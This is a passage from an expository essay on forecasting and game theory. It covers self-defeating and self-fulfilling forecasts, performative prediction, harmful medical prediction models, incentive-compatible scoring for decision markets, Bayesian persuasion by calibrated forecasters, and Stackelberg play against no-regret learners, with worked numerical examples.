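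Foster and Hart's constants are also very large. For a game as small as Chicken, with payoffs of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, their general formula allows the players' responses to change at a rate of about 3 × 10^15 per unit of forecast, while the responses described above change at a rate of 10. They didn't try to find the best constants, so real play might settle down much sooner. But the forecaster has to find a fixed point every round, and no fast general method for this is known.

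Foster and Hart also point out that a much cruder method reaches the same result. The players could agree on a list of possible strategies, try them in order, and keep the first one nobody objects to. The forecasting method has the advantage that each player's behaviour makes sense at every step, because she is always responding to a forecast with a good record.

### How much a public forecaster can coordinate

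Hart's slides describe a "law of conservation of coordination", under which coordination must appear either in the equilibrium or in the process that leads to it. Players with private forecasts arrange nothing beforehand and end up with correlated actions, whereas players who share a forecast are coordinated from the start and end up near equilibria in which they randomize independently.

A public forecast can't replace the umpire, because the umpire's scheme depends on secrecy. If both drivers knew that the umpire had told both to yield, each would prefer to go. In Chicken, the drivers' combined payoff in a correlated equilibrium can be anything from 7.2 to 10.5 a round. A public forecast limits the drivers to mixtures of Nash equilibria, where the total is between 9 and 9.33, so it rules out both the lowest and highest combined payoffs.

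For commuters, a public forecast is most useful when there are several equilibria and everyone has to settle on the same one. Suppose 100 commuters choose between two tunnels, and each tunnel takes 0.4 minutes for every car that uses it. If they split evenly, each trip takes 20 minutes. If the forecast is 20 minutes for both tunnels and all the commuters break ties in favour of the northern one, they all spend 40 minutes in it, and their response makes the forecast wrong. If they respond smoothly, they each choose at random when the forecasts are equal, so the split is roughly even and the forecast is about right.

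Noarov and colleagues' road-by-road forecasts would suit a larger network, but their guarantee assumes that each day's traffic doesn't depend on the forecast drawn at random that day. This is reasonable if few drivers follow the service. If most do, the service could draw a separate forecast for each driver, so that the rest of the traffic doesn't depend on hers. Each driver would then have a private forecast, as Foster and Vohra's players do.

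### Equilibrium and the good of the group

Three claims about people who follow forecasts are easy to confuse: that none of them has regret, that their play is close to an equilibrium, and that the equilibrium is good for the group.

Regret compares one player's choices with alternatives while holding everyone else's choices fixed, so it doesn't account for how the others would have reacted, including an opponent who has learned to exploit a predictable player. If every player has low swap regret, the record of their joint play is close to a correlated equilibrium, but we can infer little about joint play from one player's low swap regret. Low external regret for every player doesn't guarantee a result close to a correlated equilibrium when players have three or more actions.

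Even an exact equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Suppose the 100 commuters choose between one tunnel, which still takes 0.4 minutes per car using it, and a ring road that always takes 41 minutes. The service forecasts 40 minutes for the tunnel and 41 for the ring road. All 100 take the tunnel, so it takes 40 minutes. The forecast is correct every day, no commuter has regret of any kind, and their play is a Nash equilibrium.

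| Cars in the tunnel | Tunnel time | Ring road time | Average journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 minutes | 41 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 50 | 20 minutes | 41 minutes | 30.5 minutes |

If half the commuters took each road and the two halves swapped every day, each commuter would save an average of 9.5 minutes a day. No commuter's regret includes this saving, because a commuter who moves to the ring road on her own loses a minute, while the other 99 save 0.4 minutes each, or 39.6 minutes in total.

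Better forecasts can't fix this. The tunnel is faster for each commuter whatever the others do, so the only correlated equilibrium is for everyone to use it. To persuade half of them to take the ring road, the service would have to predict that the tunnel will take more than 41 minutes when it would then take 20, and commuters would soon stop believing the forecasts. The city could instead charge a toll that commuters dislike as much as 21 extra minutes of driving. An even split would then be an equilibrium, and the service could forecast it truthfully. The commuters as a group are better off if the city returns the money to them.

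## Forecasts that change what they predict

The case for following calibrated forecasts assumes that acting on a forecast does not change the outcome. This assumption is false when thousands of drivers follow the same traffic service, or when a doctor gives a treatment meant to change the patient's chances. In such cases, acting on the forecast can prevent the predicted outcome or bring it about. It can also lead people to avoid the one choice that would have shown the forecast to be wrong.

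### Self-defeating forecasts

Suppose 100 drivers choose between two roads every morning. Road A takes 10 minutes when empty and road B takes 20, and each car adds 0.2 minutes to the road it uses. All the drivers take the road with the shorter forecast time.

| Forecast | Cars on A | Time on A | Time on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is faster | 100 | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| B is faster | 0 | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
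| Both take 25 minutes | 75, if the forecast is to come true | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |

If the service announces that one road is faster, everyone takes it and it becomes the slower one, so the only forecast that can come true is a tie. The same is true whenever drivers are identical and each road, when carrying all the traffic, is slower than the other road when empty. A forecast of a tie comes true only if exactly 75 drivers choose A, and equal forecast times give them no reason to split that way. If each driver tosses a coin, about 50 take each road, so A takes about 20 minutes and B about 30.

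It helps here, as it did with the two tunnels, if people respond gradually to the forecasts. Suppose each driver has a 50% chance of choosing A when the forecasts are equal, and that this chance rises by 12.5 percentage points for each minute by which A's forecast is shorter. If the service forecasts 24.2 minutes for A and 25.8 for B, about 71 drivers choose A, and both forecasts come true on average.

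A single powerful follower can have the same effect as a crowd. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example in which an event has an 80% chance of happening if no one intervenes and a 25% chance if someone does. The event could be a wave of infections, and the intervention a lockdown that a health authority imposes whenever the forecast is above 50%. A forecast above 50% then makes the true chance 25%, and a forecast of 50% or less leaves it at 80%, so no forecast is correct.

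### When a correct forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible for this reason. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, showed that he was too pessimistic. Let *R*(*P*) be the result that follows when the forecaster announces *P*. The forecast is correct if

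$$P=R(P),$$

which makes it a *fixed point* of *R*. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, gives the conditions that both 1954 papers used: a fixed point exists if *R* is continuous and its values are bounded.

When the forecast is a probability, *R*(*P*) must lie between 0 and 1, so *R*(*P*) − *P* is zero or positive at *P* = 0 and zero or negative at *P* = 1. If *R* has no jumps, then *R*(*P*) = *P* for some *P* from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for forecasts of several quantities at once.

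The health authority's rule has a jump at 50%. Suppose instead that the authority's probability of imposing a lockdown rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 40% to 1 at a forecast of 60%. A forecast of 50.7% then leads to a lockdown 53% of the time, which makes the chance of a wave 50.7%, as forecast.

The proof doesn't show how to find the correct forecast. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know *R*, including how far people believe the forecast, which a public forecaster may never learn. A fixed point can also fail to exist in economies that look well behaved. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, finds this can happen in a model of market equilibrium under uncertainty unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still maintained that most self-defeating cases have at least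 one correct public prediction.

### Why randomising is no longer enough

Drawing each forecast at random protects a forecaster only if the outcome can't depend on the draw. When drivers or health authorities respond to the figure drawn, the outcome does depend on it, so random drawing no longer protects the forecaster.

In the lockdown example, the forecaster can still mix forecasts of 50% and 50.1% so that the errors cancel for anyone who treats the two figures as the same. But whatever the mixture, the event happens after 80% of the forecasts of 50% and 25% of the forecasts of 50.1%.

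*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that this partial success is always possible, even if the forecaster doesn't know how people react and the reaction has jumps. For any finite list of tests that vary continuously with the forecast, the forecaster can learn from *n* cases to pass them all, with an error that shrinks like 1/√*n*. As with smooth calibration, the guarantee doesn't cover someone who switches actions between two nearly equal forecasts. This excludes the health authority, the user whose decision matters most, because it switches in this way and its switch causes the jump.

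Passing the tests may also require nearly useless forecasts. In Perdomo's example, an event's chance is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. To pass every continuous test, the forecaster has to stay close to 50%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.25. Always forecasting 0% would be off by one point and would score a much better 0.01.

### Stable and optimal forecasts

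Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, distinguish two goals for a forecaster whose predictions affect the data. Let *D*(*θ*) be the distribution of cases that results from using a model with parameters *θ*, and let *ℓ* be the loss. A model is *performatively stable* if

$$\theta_S\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

and *performatively optimal* if

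$$\theta_O\in\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb E_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged. An optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is judged on the data that it would produce.

One of their examples, with numbers filled in, shows how the stable forecast and the best-scoring forecast can differ. An event has a 70% chance if the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point on the forecast raises the chance by 0.2 points. A second, equally common event responds the same way but has a 30% chance at a forecast of 50%. The stable forecast for the first event is 75%, because announcing it makes the chance 75%. But a forecaster who wants the best Brier score should announce 83%, which makes the chance only 77%. This exaggeration makes the event more predictable and so improves the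 score from 0.188 to 0.183 (lower is better). A straightforward decision maker would prefer the stable forecast because she can take it at face value.

Forecasters often reach a stable model by retraining. Starting from 50%, the retrained forecasts in this example are 70%, 74% and 74.8%, and they converge to 75%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. If the response has a jump, retraining may never converge. For example, if the outcome is 1 for forecasts below one half and 0 for all others, the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0.

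### Self-fulfilling forecasts

Palacio-Vera contrasts traffic jams, in which people avoid what they expect others to do, with bank runs, in which they copy it. Depositors withdraw their money if they believe a forecast that everyone will, and leave it in the bank if they believe a forecast that no one will. Either forecast comes true if depositors believe it, so the forecaster can't use accuracy to decide which one to publish.

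Doctors face this problem when they reserve a treatment for patients with good prospects. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and then treats only the patients with the best predictions. These patients have slow-growing tumours, which respond less well to radiotherapy than fast-growing ones.

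Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind.

| | Survivors with treatment | Survivors without treatment | Survivors under the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70 | 65 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 120 | 85 | 90 |

The new policy costs 30 patients their lives within six months. Treating only the fast-growing tumours would have cost five.

The *AUC*, the usual measure of accuracy, rises from 0.60 to 0.75 because the patients with poor predictions now die more often. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half.

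van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this happens in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of survival, a policy of treating only those with good predictions can't lower the AUC. The policy does harm if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefited. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on the old data. In this setting, someone who knows the earlier policy can work out whether the model did harm from the change in AUC.

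| Patients treated under the model | Earlier policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the best prospects | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with the best prospects | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at highest risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at highest risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row shows how a hospital might abandon a good model. If doctors start giving an effective drug to the patients at highest risk of a heart attack, those patients have fewer heart attacks, and the model becomes worse at separating them from the others.

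A calibration check would detect the change at the cancer centre, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% of them now survive. But it wouldn't show whether the change was good. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, it did not change treatment in a way that affected outcomes, so a model that improves care must lose its calibration.

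Retraining the model to restore its calibration would make matters worse here. The retrained model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, the centre would keep withholding treatment from them, and 20% of them would survive. The model would then be calibrated and performatively stable, and its record would give the centre no reason to reconsider.

### What regret leaves out

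Regret can't detect the harm either, because it compares actions while holding the outcomes fixed. Suppose the doctors value a patient's survival at 100 and put the side effects of treatment at −10. For the 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, the payoffs are:

| | Survivors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment, as recorded | 20 | 2,000 |
| Treatment, as regret counts it | 20 | 1,000 |
| Treatment, as it would have turned out | 50 | 4,000 |

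The regret calculation favours withholding treatment by 1,000, when withholding it was actually worse by 2,000. It would favour withholding treatment from every patient, because only the side effects differ once survival is held fixed. A lockdown that prevents a wave of infections looks wasteful for the same reason.

The doctors can repair the definition by making the outcome a pair of results for each patient, *y*₀ without treatment and *y*₁ with it. The doctor's choice determines which result occurs but doesn't change the pair. The payoff, 100*y*₀ without treatment and 100*y*₁ − 10 with it, is linear in the pair. If forecasts of both results are calibrated, the original proof applies, and the best response is to treat whenever treatment raises the chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points.

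### Forecasting the result of each action

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that forecasting the result of each action separately also deals with self-defeating forecasts. The health authority's forecaster can announce an 80% chance of a wave without a lockdown and a 25% chance with one. Both figures are correct whatever the authority decides. Climate scientists similarly forecast temperatures for several emissions scenarios.

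The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. It can fail if, for example, an alarming forecast also leads people to stay at home by choice. Boeken and colleagues prove that someone who knows only which quantities influence which can't relax that requirement. If the forecast can affect the outcome in any other way, no forecast would be correct in at least one case consistent with that knowledge.

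Separate forecasts are less helpful to a crowd. The traffic service could truthfully announce that road A takes 10 minutes plus 0.2 minutes for each car, but a driver would still have to guess how many cars will take it.

Treatment decisions also require causal knowledge. In old hospital records, treated patients may have survived more often only because doctors chose to treat the stronger ones. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict the result of each treatment. Developers can build these from large randomised trials, or from ordinary records if they can measure everything that influenced both the treatment and the result. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say the best test of whether a model is safe to use is to give it to randomly selected doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Such a trial is expensive, but it directly measures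 any harm from using the model.

### Forecasts that are never tested

Even when each action has its own forecast, only the chosen action produces a result to check. Suppose a foundation funds either a northern or a southern project in each round, and a success is worth 100. Northern projects succeed 50% of the time and southern ones 25%, but the forecaster announces 20% for the north and 25% for the south, so the foundation always funds the south. After 100 rounds it has earned about 2,500, when funding the north would have earned about 5,000. Its results match the southern forecast, and they don't reveal that the northern forecast was too low because it never funded a northern project.

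Only a forecast that is too pessimistic can prevent the projects that would test it. If the forecaster had instead been too optimistic and announced 60% for the south, the foundation would have funded southern projects and soon discovered the mistake.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a case in which a hospital doesn't offer ECMO, a way of oxygenating blood outside the body, to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. ECMO may improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would not find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that such forecasts impede learning even when they don't change the outcome. Even if a patient would have died with treatment, a death after doctors withheld it can't show that they were right.

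*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This keeps a model from learning too much from its own decisions, but leaves it with less data. If no patient with a poor prediction receives treatment, the method can't show how those patients would have fared with it.

### Why honest forecasts need some random choice

A forecaster may also underrate the better project on purpose. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm on *decision markets*, in which traders bet on the result of each possible action and the decision maker uses the prices to choose one. The example has the same success rates as the two projects. Suppose the foundation penalises the forecaster by the Brier score for the project that it funds. Honest forecasts of 50% for the north and 25% for the south lead it to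 fund the north, for an average penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster announces 20% for the north, the foundation funds the south instead, where success is easier to predict, and the average penalty falls to 0.19.

Changing the scoring rule cannot fully solve this problem if the foundation always funds the project with the higher forecast. Building on Othman and Sandholm's result, Boeken and colleagues show that in that case the forecast for the rejected project can affect a proper score only by changing which project is chosen, so the forecaster never has a strict incentive to get that forecast right.

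In 2011, Chen and co-authors proposed giving every action some chance of being chosen and dividing the score by that chance. Let *π*ₐ be the probability of choosing action *a*, *v*ₐ the forecast for it and *q*ₐ its true chance of success. The expected penalty is

$$\sum_a \pi_a\,\frac{L(v_a,q_a)}{\pi_a}=\sum_a L(v_a,q_a).$$

The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice and does best by reporting every forecast honestly. The probabilities don't cancel if some action has no chance of being chosen.

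Suppose the foundation funds the project with the lower forecast 5% of the time.

| Average penalty | Honest forecasts | Announcing 20% for the north |
|---|---|---|
| Without dividing by the probability | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Dividing by the probability | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Random choice alone therefore doesn't make the forecaster honest, but it is enough to correct an honest mistake. In 1,000 rounds the foundation would fund about 50 northern projects, and about 25 of them would succeed, compared with the ten that a 20% forecast implies.

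The drawback is that the foundation sometimes has to fund the project it expects to be worse. Once the forecasts are right, it loses an average of 1.25 a round this way, much less than the 25 a round it was losing before. The forecaster's penalties also become erratic, because a penalty for the less likely choice is multiplied by 20. If the foundation experimented only 1% of the time, the penalty would be multiplied by 100. A doctor may be unable to experiment at all if one treatment is clearly believed to be worse.

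Paying the forecaster a share of the foundation's earnings avoids the need to choose projects at random. The forecaster then wants the foundation to fund the north, but forecasts of 90% and 10% would earn the forecaster as much as 50% and 25%. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a small proper score also gives the forecaster a reason to report honestly on the funded project, as long as the foundation knows a minimum difference between the projects' expected payoffs and keeps the added score below it. This aligns the forecaster's interests with the foundation's, but if the forecaster sincerely believes that northern projects fail, someone still has to fund one to find out whether that's true.

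### Aiming for stability

Where experiments are impossible and causal knowledge is poor, a forecaster can at least aim for stable forecasts, which remain correct once people have acted on them. Stable forecasts can still lead to poor outcomes. The cancer centre's retrained model is stable, but its policy still loses 30 patients. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) likewise warn that stable models can be far from optimal, and they identify conditions under which a forecaster can search for the optimal model directly.

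Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss is strongly convex. But if the loss measures only the accuracy of the forecasts, even an optimal model may be bad for patients. The bank's forecaster, for example, gets a perfect score whether or not there is a run. Anyone who cares about the result has to include it in the loss.

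Stability is also hard to achieve when the forecaster doesn't know how strongly people will react. *Forecasting with Feedback* (Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu, 2024) shows that a forecaster who wants only to minimise squared error should then publish biased forecasts. In a simple version of the model, inflation will be 6 points above target if the central bank does nothing. For each point the forecast is above target, the bank's response lowers inflation by an uncertain amount, with a mean and standard deviation of 1 point.

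A forecast of 3 points above target is right on average, because the bank's response then lowers inflation by 3 points on average. But a higher forecast makes the effect of that response more uncertain, and at 3 points this uncertainty adds 9 to the average squared error. If the forecaster announces 2.4 points instead, inflation averages 3.6 points above target. The forecast is then too low on average, but this bias and the uncertainty together add only 7.2.

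Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu suggest that this could be one reason why the US Federal Reserve staff's inflation forecasts were too high for long periods and too low for others. In their model, the bias disappears as the forecaster becomes certain of how the central bank will respond. A central bank that wants forecasts it can take at face value should therefore tell its forecasters in advance how it will respond to their forecasts.

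## Forecasters and opponents with aims of their own

A forecaster who knows more than the decision maker can choose how much to reveal and still be perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who wants the decision maker to take a particular action can therefore be vague in whatever way leads to that action.

### A forecaster who wants convictions

The standard example comes from a 2011 paper by the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow on what they called *Bayesian persuasion*. In one version, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. A judge wants as many correct verdicts as possible, so she convicts anyone whose chance of guilt is 50% or more. A forecaster knows who is guilty but wants as many convictions as possible. The forecaster announces a 50% chance of guilt for the 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the innocent ones, and 0% for the other 40.

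| Forecasts | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The truth (0% or 100%) | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| 0% or 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |

These forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and they lead to twice as many convictions as the truth would have. The judge has no forecast-level regret, because acquitting the 60 defendants with a 50% forecast would also have been right half the time. But she gains nothing from the forecasts, because she gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing a forecast.

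The forecasts contain information, with a Brier score of 0.15, which is better than the 0.21 from announcing 30% every time. But they don't help the judge, because the forecaster reveals just enough to make her willing to convict. If she acquitted at exactly 50%, the forecaster could move one innocent defendant to the 0% group. Then 30 of the remaining 59 would be guilty, so the forecaster could honestly announce 51% for them, and the judge would convict them all.

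Calibration limits the damage. At least half of the people she convicts must be guilty, so no calibrated forecaster can get more than 60 convictions. She also can't do worse than if she treated every defendant the same way, since her external regret is never positive.

### Persuasion over a long record

Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the forecaster commits to a rule in advance and that the judge knows the rule. Without that commitment, a forecaster whom the judge trusted would be tempted to announce 50% for everyone. Jain and Perchet (2024) show in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* that a record of past forecasts can replace the commitment. Their decision maker knows neither the forecaster's rule nor how outcomes arise. In each round she checks whether the past forecasts are calibrated, with a tolerance that shrinks as the record grows. If they are, she acts as if the new forecast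 were correct. If they aren't, the forecaster incurs a penalty. Announcing 50% for everyone would fail this check, because only 30% of defendants are guilty.

Suppose the forecaster knows the true chances, which follow a stable long-run pattern. Jain and Perchet prove that this forecaster's possible calibrated forecasts are exactly those made by pooling truthful forecasts, or equivalently, those no more refined than the truth in DeGroot and Fienberg's sense. If the penalty for failing the calibration test is large enough, the forecaster's highest possible long-run payoff equals what a binding commitment would have earned. A small penalty might not be enough, because the forecaster could fail the test on purpose in some rounds to get a more favourable mix of cases in the others.

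One of their examples is a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be high or low. The market stays in the same state 95% of the time, so a truthful forecast would put the chance of a high market at 5% or 95%. The platform wants to look precise, but users spend more time on it when its forecasts are vague. For some weights on these two aims, the calibrated forecasts that serve the platform best are 15% and 85%. When the true chance is 5%, it announces 15% eight times out of nine and 85% otherwise, and it does the reverse when the true chance is 95%. A user who invests whenever the forecast is above 50% is then right 85% of the time instead of 95%.

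A forecaster needs some information about individual defendants to persuade a judge this way. If each defendant independently has a 30% chance of being guilty, a forecaster who can't tell them apart can stay calibrated only by announcing about 30% nearly every time, so the judge convicts almost nobody.

### A small allowance for error

Real tests have to allow some error. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study a forecaster whose expected calibration error may be as large as *ε*, and a decision maker who trusts any forecaster within that limit. The judge's forecaster can use the allowance to announce 50% for a group in which fewer than half are guilty. If the group is a share *c* of all defendants and includes all the guilty ones, the calibration error is

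$$c\left(0.5-\frac{0.3}{c}\right)=0.5c-0.3 .$$

Setting this equal to *ε* gives *c* = 0.6 + 2*ε*.

| Permitted error | Convicted | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

The judge now does worse than if she had ignored the forecasts. Her regret is 2*ε* per case, the maximum possible with an expected calibration error of *ε* and payoffs between 0 and 1. An honest forecaster with the same calibration error would probably harm her less, because not all of the errors would change her verdict.

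When the record is short, the forecaster has some leeway even if the judge intends to give none. In the second row, 70 defendants have a forecast of 50%, and 30 of them are guilty instead of the expected 35. If every forecast had been correct and the cases were independent, 30 or fewer would be guilty about 14% of the time by chance.

Feng and Tang also work out where a forecaster should use the allowance when its payoff depends only on the decision maker's action. In at least one optimal plan, high forecasts are too high, low forecasts are too low, and those in the middle are calibrated. They suggest this could explain why neural networks are often miscalibrated at the extremes. The comparison is loose, because the loss used to train a network depends on the outcome as well as the forecast.

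A larger allowance for calibration error can even help the decision maker. Suppose the true chance is either 10% or 90%, and the forecaster would profit most from a forecast of 95%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster can never announce 95% and may prefer to say 50% every time. A forecaster allowed a small error may instead separate the two kinds of case and announce 95% when the true chance is 90%, which tells the decision maker much more.

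### Persuasive forecasts learned from data

The forecasters discussed so far know the true chances. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) considers a forecaster who has only past cases, each with too many features to estimate its true chance. The forecaster chooses a predictor from a finite list, or a random mixture of them, to get the best results for itself while keeping the forecasts decision calibrated for every user. The algorithm sets up a game in which one player picks the predictor and the other looks for the calibration condition that the predictor violates most.

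With enough data, the forecaster earns nearly as much as the best decision-calibrated mixture on the list. Each user's swap regret is small because the forecasts are nearly decision calibrated. The number of cases needed grows only logarithmically with the number of users, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 16.

Decision calibration doesn't give a forecaster any more influence over a single user than full calibration does. Replacing every forecast in a best-response region with the average for that region would make the forecasts fully calibrated without changing the user's actions. The forecaster can therefore still get at most 60 convictions from the judge.

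A forecaster can persuade users without harming them. The paper's examples include an electricity company whose forecasts of strain on the grid encourage people to save power, and a government whose farming forecasts lead to a more varied choice of crops. Whether the forecaster's aims are good or bad, users are guaranteed little swap regret, but they may learn much less than the forecaster could have told them.

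### The value of committing first

The judge could do better by announcing in advance that she will convict only when the forecast is 100%. The forecaster's best calibrated plan is then to announce 100% for the 30 guilty defendants, and all 100 verdicts are correct. Regret doesn't measure this improvement, because it is calculated as if the forecaster would make the same forecasts under any rule. But the judge has to know how well informed the forecaster is. If the forecaster could never be more than 90% sure, the judge would convict nobody under this rule.

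Game theorists call a player who commits first the *leader* and the one who responds the *follower*. The leader may commit to a mixture *α* of actions, and BR(*α*) is the follower's set of best responses to it. If *u* is the leader's payoff, the *Stackelberg value* is

$$V=\max_{\alpha}\ \max_{b\,\in\,\mathrm{BR}(\alpha)} u(\alpha,b).$$

Suppose a taxpayer saves 10 by cheating but pays a fine of 40 if audited. An audit costs the tax authority 5 and recovers any unpaid tax, and the fine goes to another department. If neither side can commit, the only Nash equilibrium is for the authority to audit 20% of returns and the taxpayer to cheat half the time. This costs the authority an average of 5 per return. If the authority commits to auditing 20%, the taxpayer has nothing to gain by cheating. If he is then honest, the average cost falls to 1, so the authority's Stackelberg value is −1.

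The authority doesn't have to announce its policy if it plays repeatedly against someone who learns. If it audits 21% of returns at random, the taxpayer loses 0.5 on average by cheating, so a taxpayer whose average external regret tends to zero can cheat only on a share of returns that also tends to zero. The authority's cost then approaches 1.05. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that a leader can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value this way in any game where the follower has no redundant actions.

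### Why low swap regret protects a follower

Deng and colleagues also prove that a leader can't get more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a follower with no swap regret. Take the *n*(*b*) rounds on which the follower played *b*, and let *α*(*b*) be the leader's average play on those rounds. Without swap regret, *b* must be a best response to *α*(*b*). The leader therefore earned no more on those rounds than by committing to *α*(*b*) and having the follower respond with *b*, which is at most *V*. Averaging over the follower's actions gives

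$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,b_t)=\sum_b\frac{n(b)}{T}\,u(\alpha(b),b)\le V,$$

where *x*ₜ and *b*ₜ are the two players' actions in round *t*.

Low external regret is not enough. In a version of their example, the leader chooses a row, the follower chooses a column, and the leader's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

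The leader gains only when the follower plays Right against Bottom. A leader who commits has to play Top at least half the time, or the follower will prefer Middle to Right. The leader then earns at most 0 on average from Right, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the follower forecasts that the leader will play each action as often as they have so far, and best-responds to that forecast. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for the next 500.

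| Rounds | Leader | Follower | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

The leader earns 0.9 a round. The follower earns 0 in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so her external regret is zero. But she would have earned 450 if she had played Middle instead of Right each time, so her swap regret is 450. Her forecasts are far from calibrated, because they still give Top a substantial chance long after the leader has stopped playing it.

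Hedge and several other standard learning algorithms behave almost like this follower, because they rarely choose an action whose past total is well below another's. Deng and colleagues call such algorithms *mean-based* and show that a leader can get more than the Stackelberg value against all of them in a game like this one. Low external regret does protect a follower who has only two actions, such as the taxpayer, or who plays a game in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

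Even then, a leader may make small gains. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, give the example of a goalkeeper, the learner, who leans towards the side that would have been best to cover so far. A kicker, the leader, who knows this can vary her shots to exploit it. Her total gain over *T* rounds can be of order √*T*, which averages about 0.01 a round over 10,000 rounds if the constant is 1. They show that errors in the learner's estimates don't always prevent such gains.

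A forecaster can exploit a mean-based listener too. Jain and Perchet describe one who uses two labels, "low" and "high". For the first half of the record, "low" means a 20% chance and "high" means 80%. The forecaster then swaps the labels. The listener learns what each label means from its whole record, so she adjusts too slowly. The forecaster earns about 2.5 a round, compared with 2 from the best calibrated forecasts. The listener earns 5, compared with 6.4 from truthful forecasts, yet no fixed response to each label would have earned her more. A calibration test would have caught the swap, because "low" would have stood for a forecast of 20%, but after the swap the event happened 80% of the time when the label was "low".

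### Opponents of calibrated players

*Calibrated Stackelberg Games* (Haghtalab, Podimata and Yang, 2023) studies a follower who never sees the leader's strategy in advance and best-responds to forecasts of it. The forecasts must be decision calibrated for the follower over the whole record and within every long enough stretch of rounds.

The leader's long-run average payoff then can't exceed the Stackelberg value, but a leader who starts out knowing nothing about the follower's payoffs can reach it. The leader tries different mixtures long enough to see how the follower responds, then settles on a good one. Requiring the follower's forecasts to be right on each stretch of rounds speeds this up, because a follower whose forecasts are right only over the whole record might take a long time to react to a new mixture. The leader also chooses a mixture slightly inside a best-response region, so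 that small forecast errors don't change the follower's action.

This ceiling on the leader's payoff doesn't guarantee the follower a good result. In the game of Chicken, East can go every time. West's calibrated forecast is that East will go, so West yields every time and earns 2, while East earns the Stackelberg value of 7. West has no regret of any kind. East might give way if West refused to yield and both earned nothing for a while, but a straightforward decision maker never tries this.

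### Contracts without a shared prior

Calibrated forecasts can also help a leader design a contract or a policy. Economists usually assume that the leader (the *principal*) and the follower (the *agent*) start with the same probabilities for whatever is uncertain, called a *common prior*. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (Camara, Hartline and Johnsen, 2020) replaces the common prior with a calibrated forecast.

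In their main example, a drug company designs a trial for each new drug, and a regulator approves the drug if the result makes it at least 50% likely to be good. Suppose both know that a third of drugs are good. The trial that is best for the company passes all the good drugs and half of the bad ones, so the regulator approves two-thirds of all drugs. This is the same problem the judge faced, and the regulator gains nothing from the trials.

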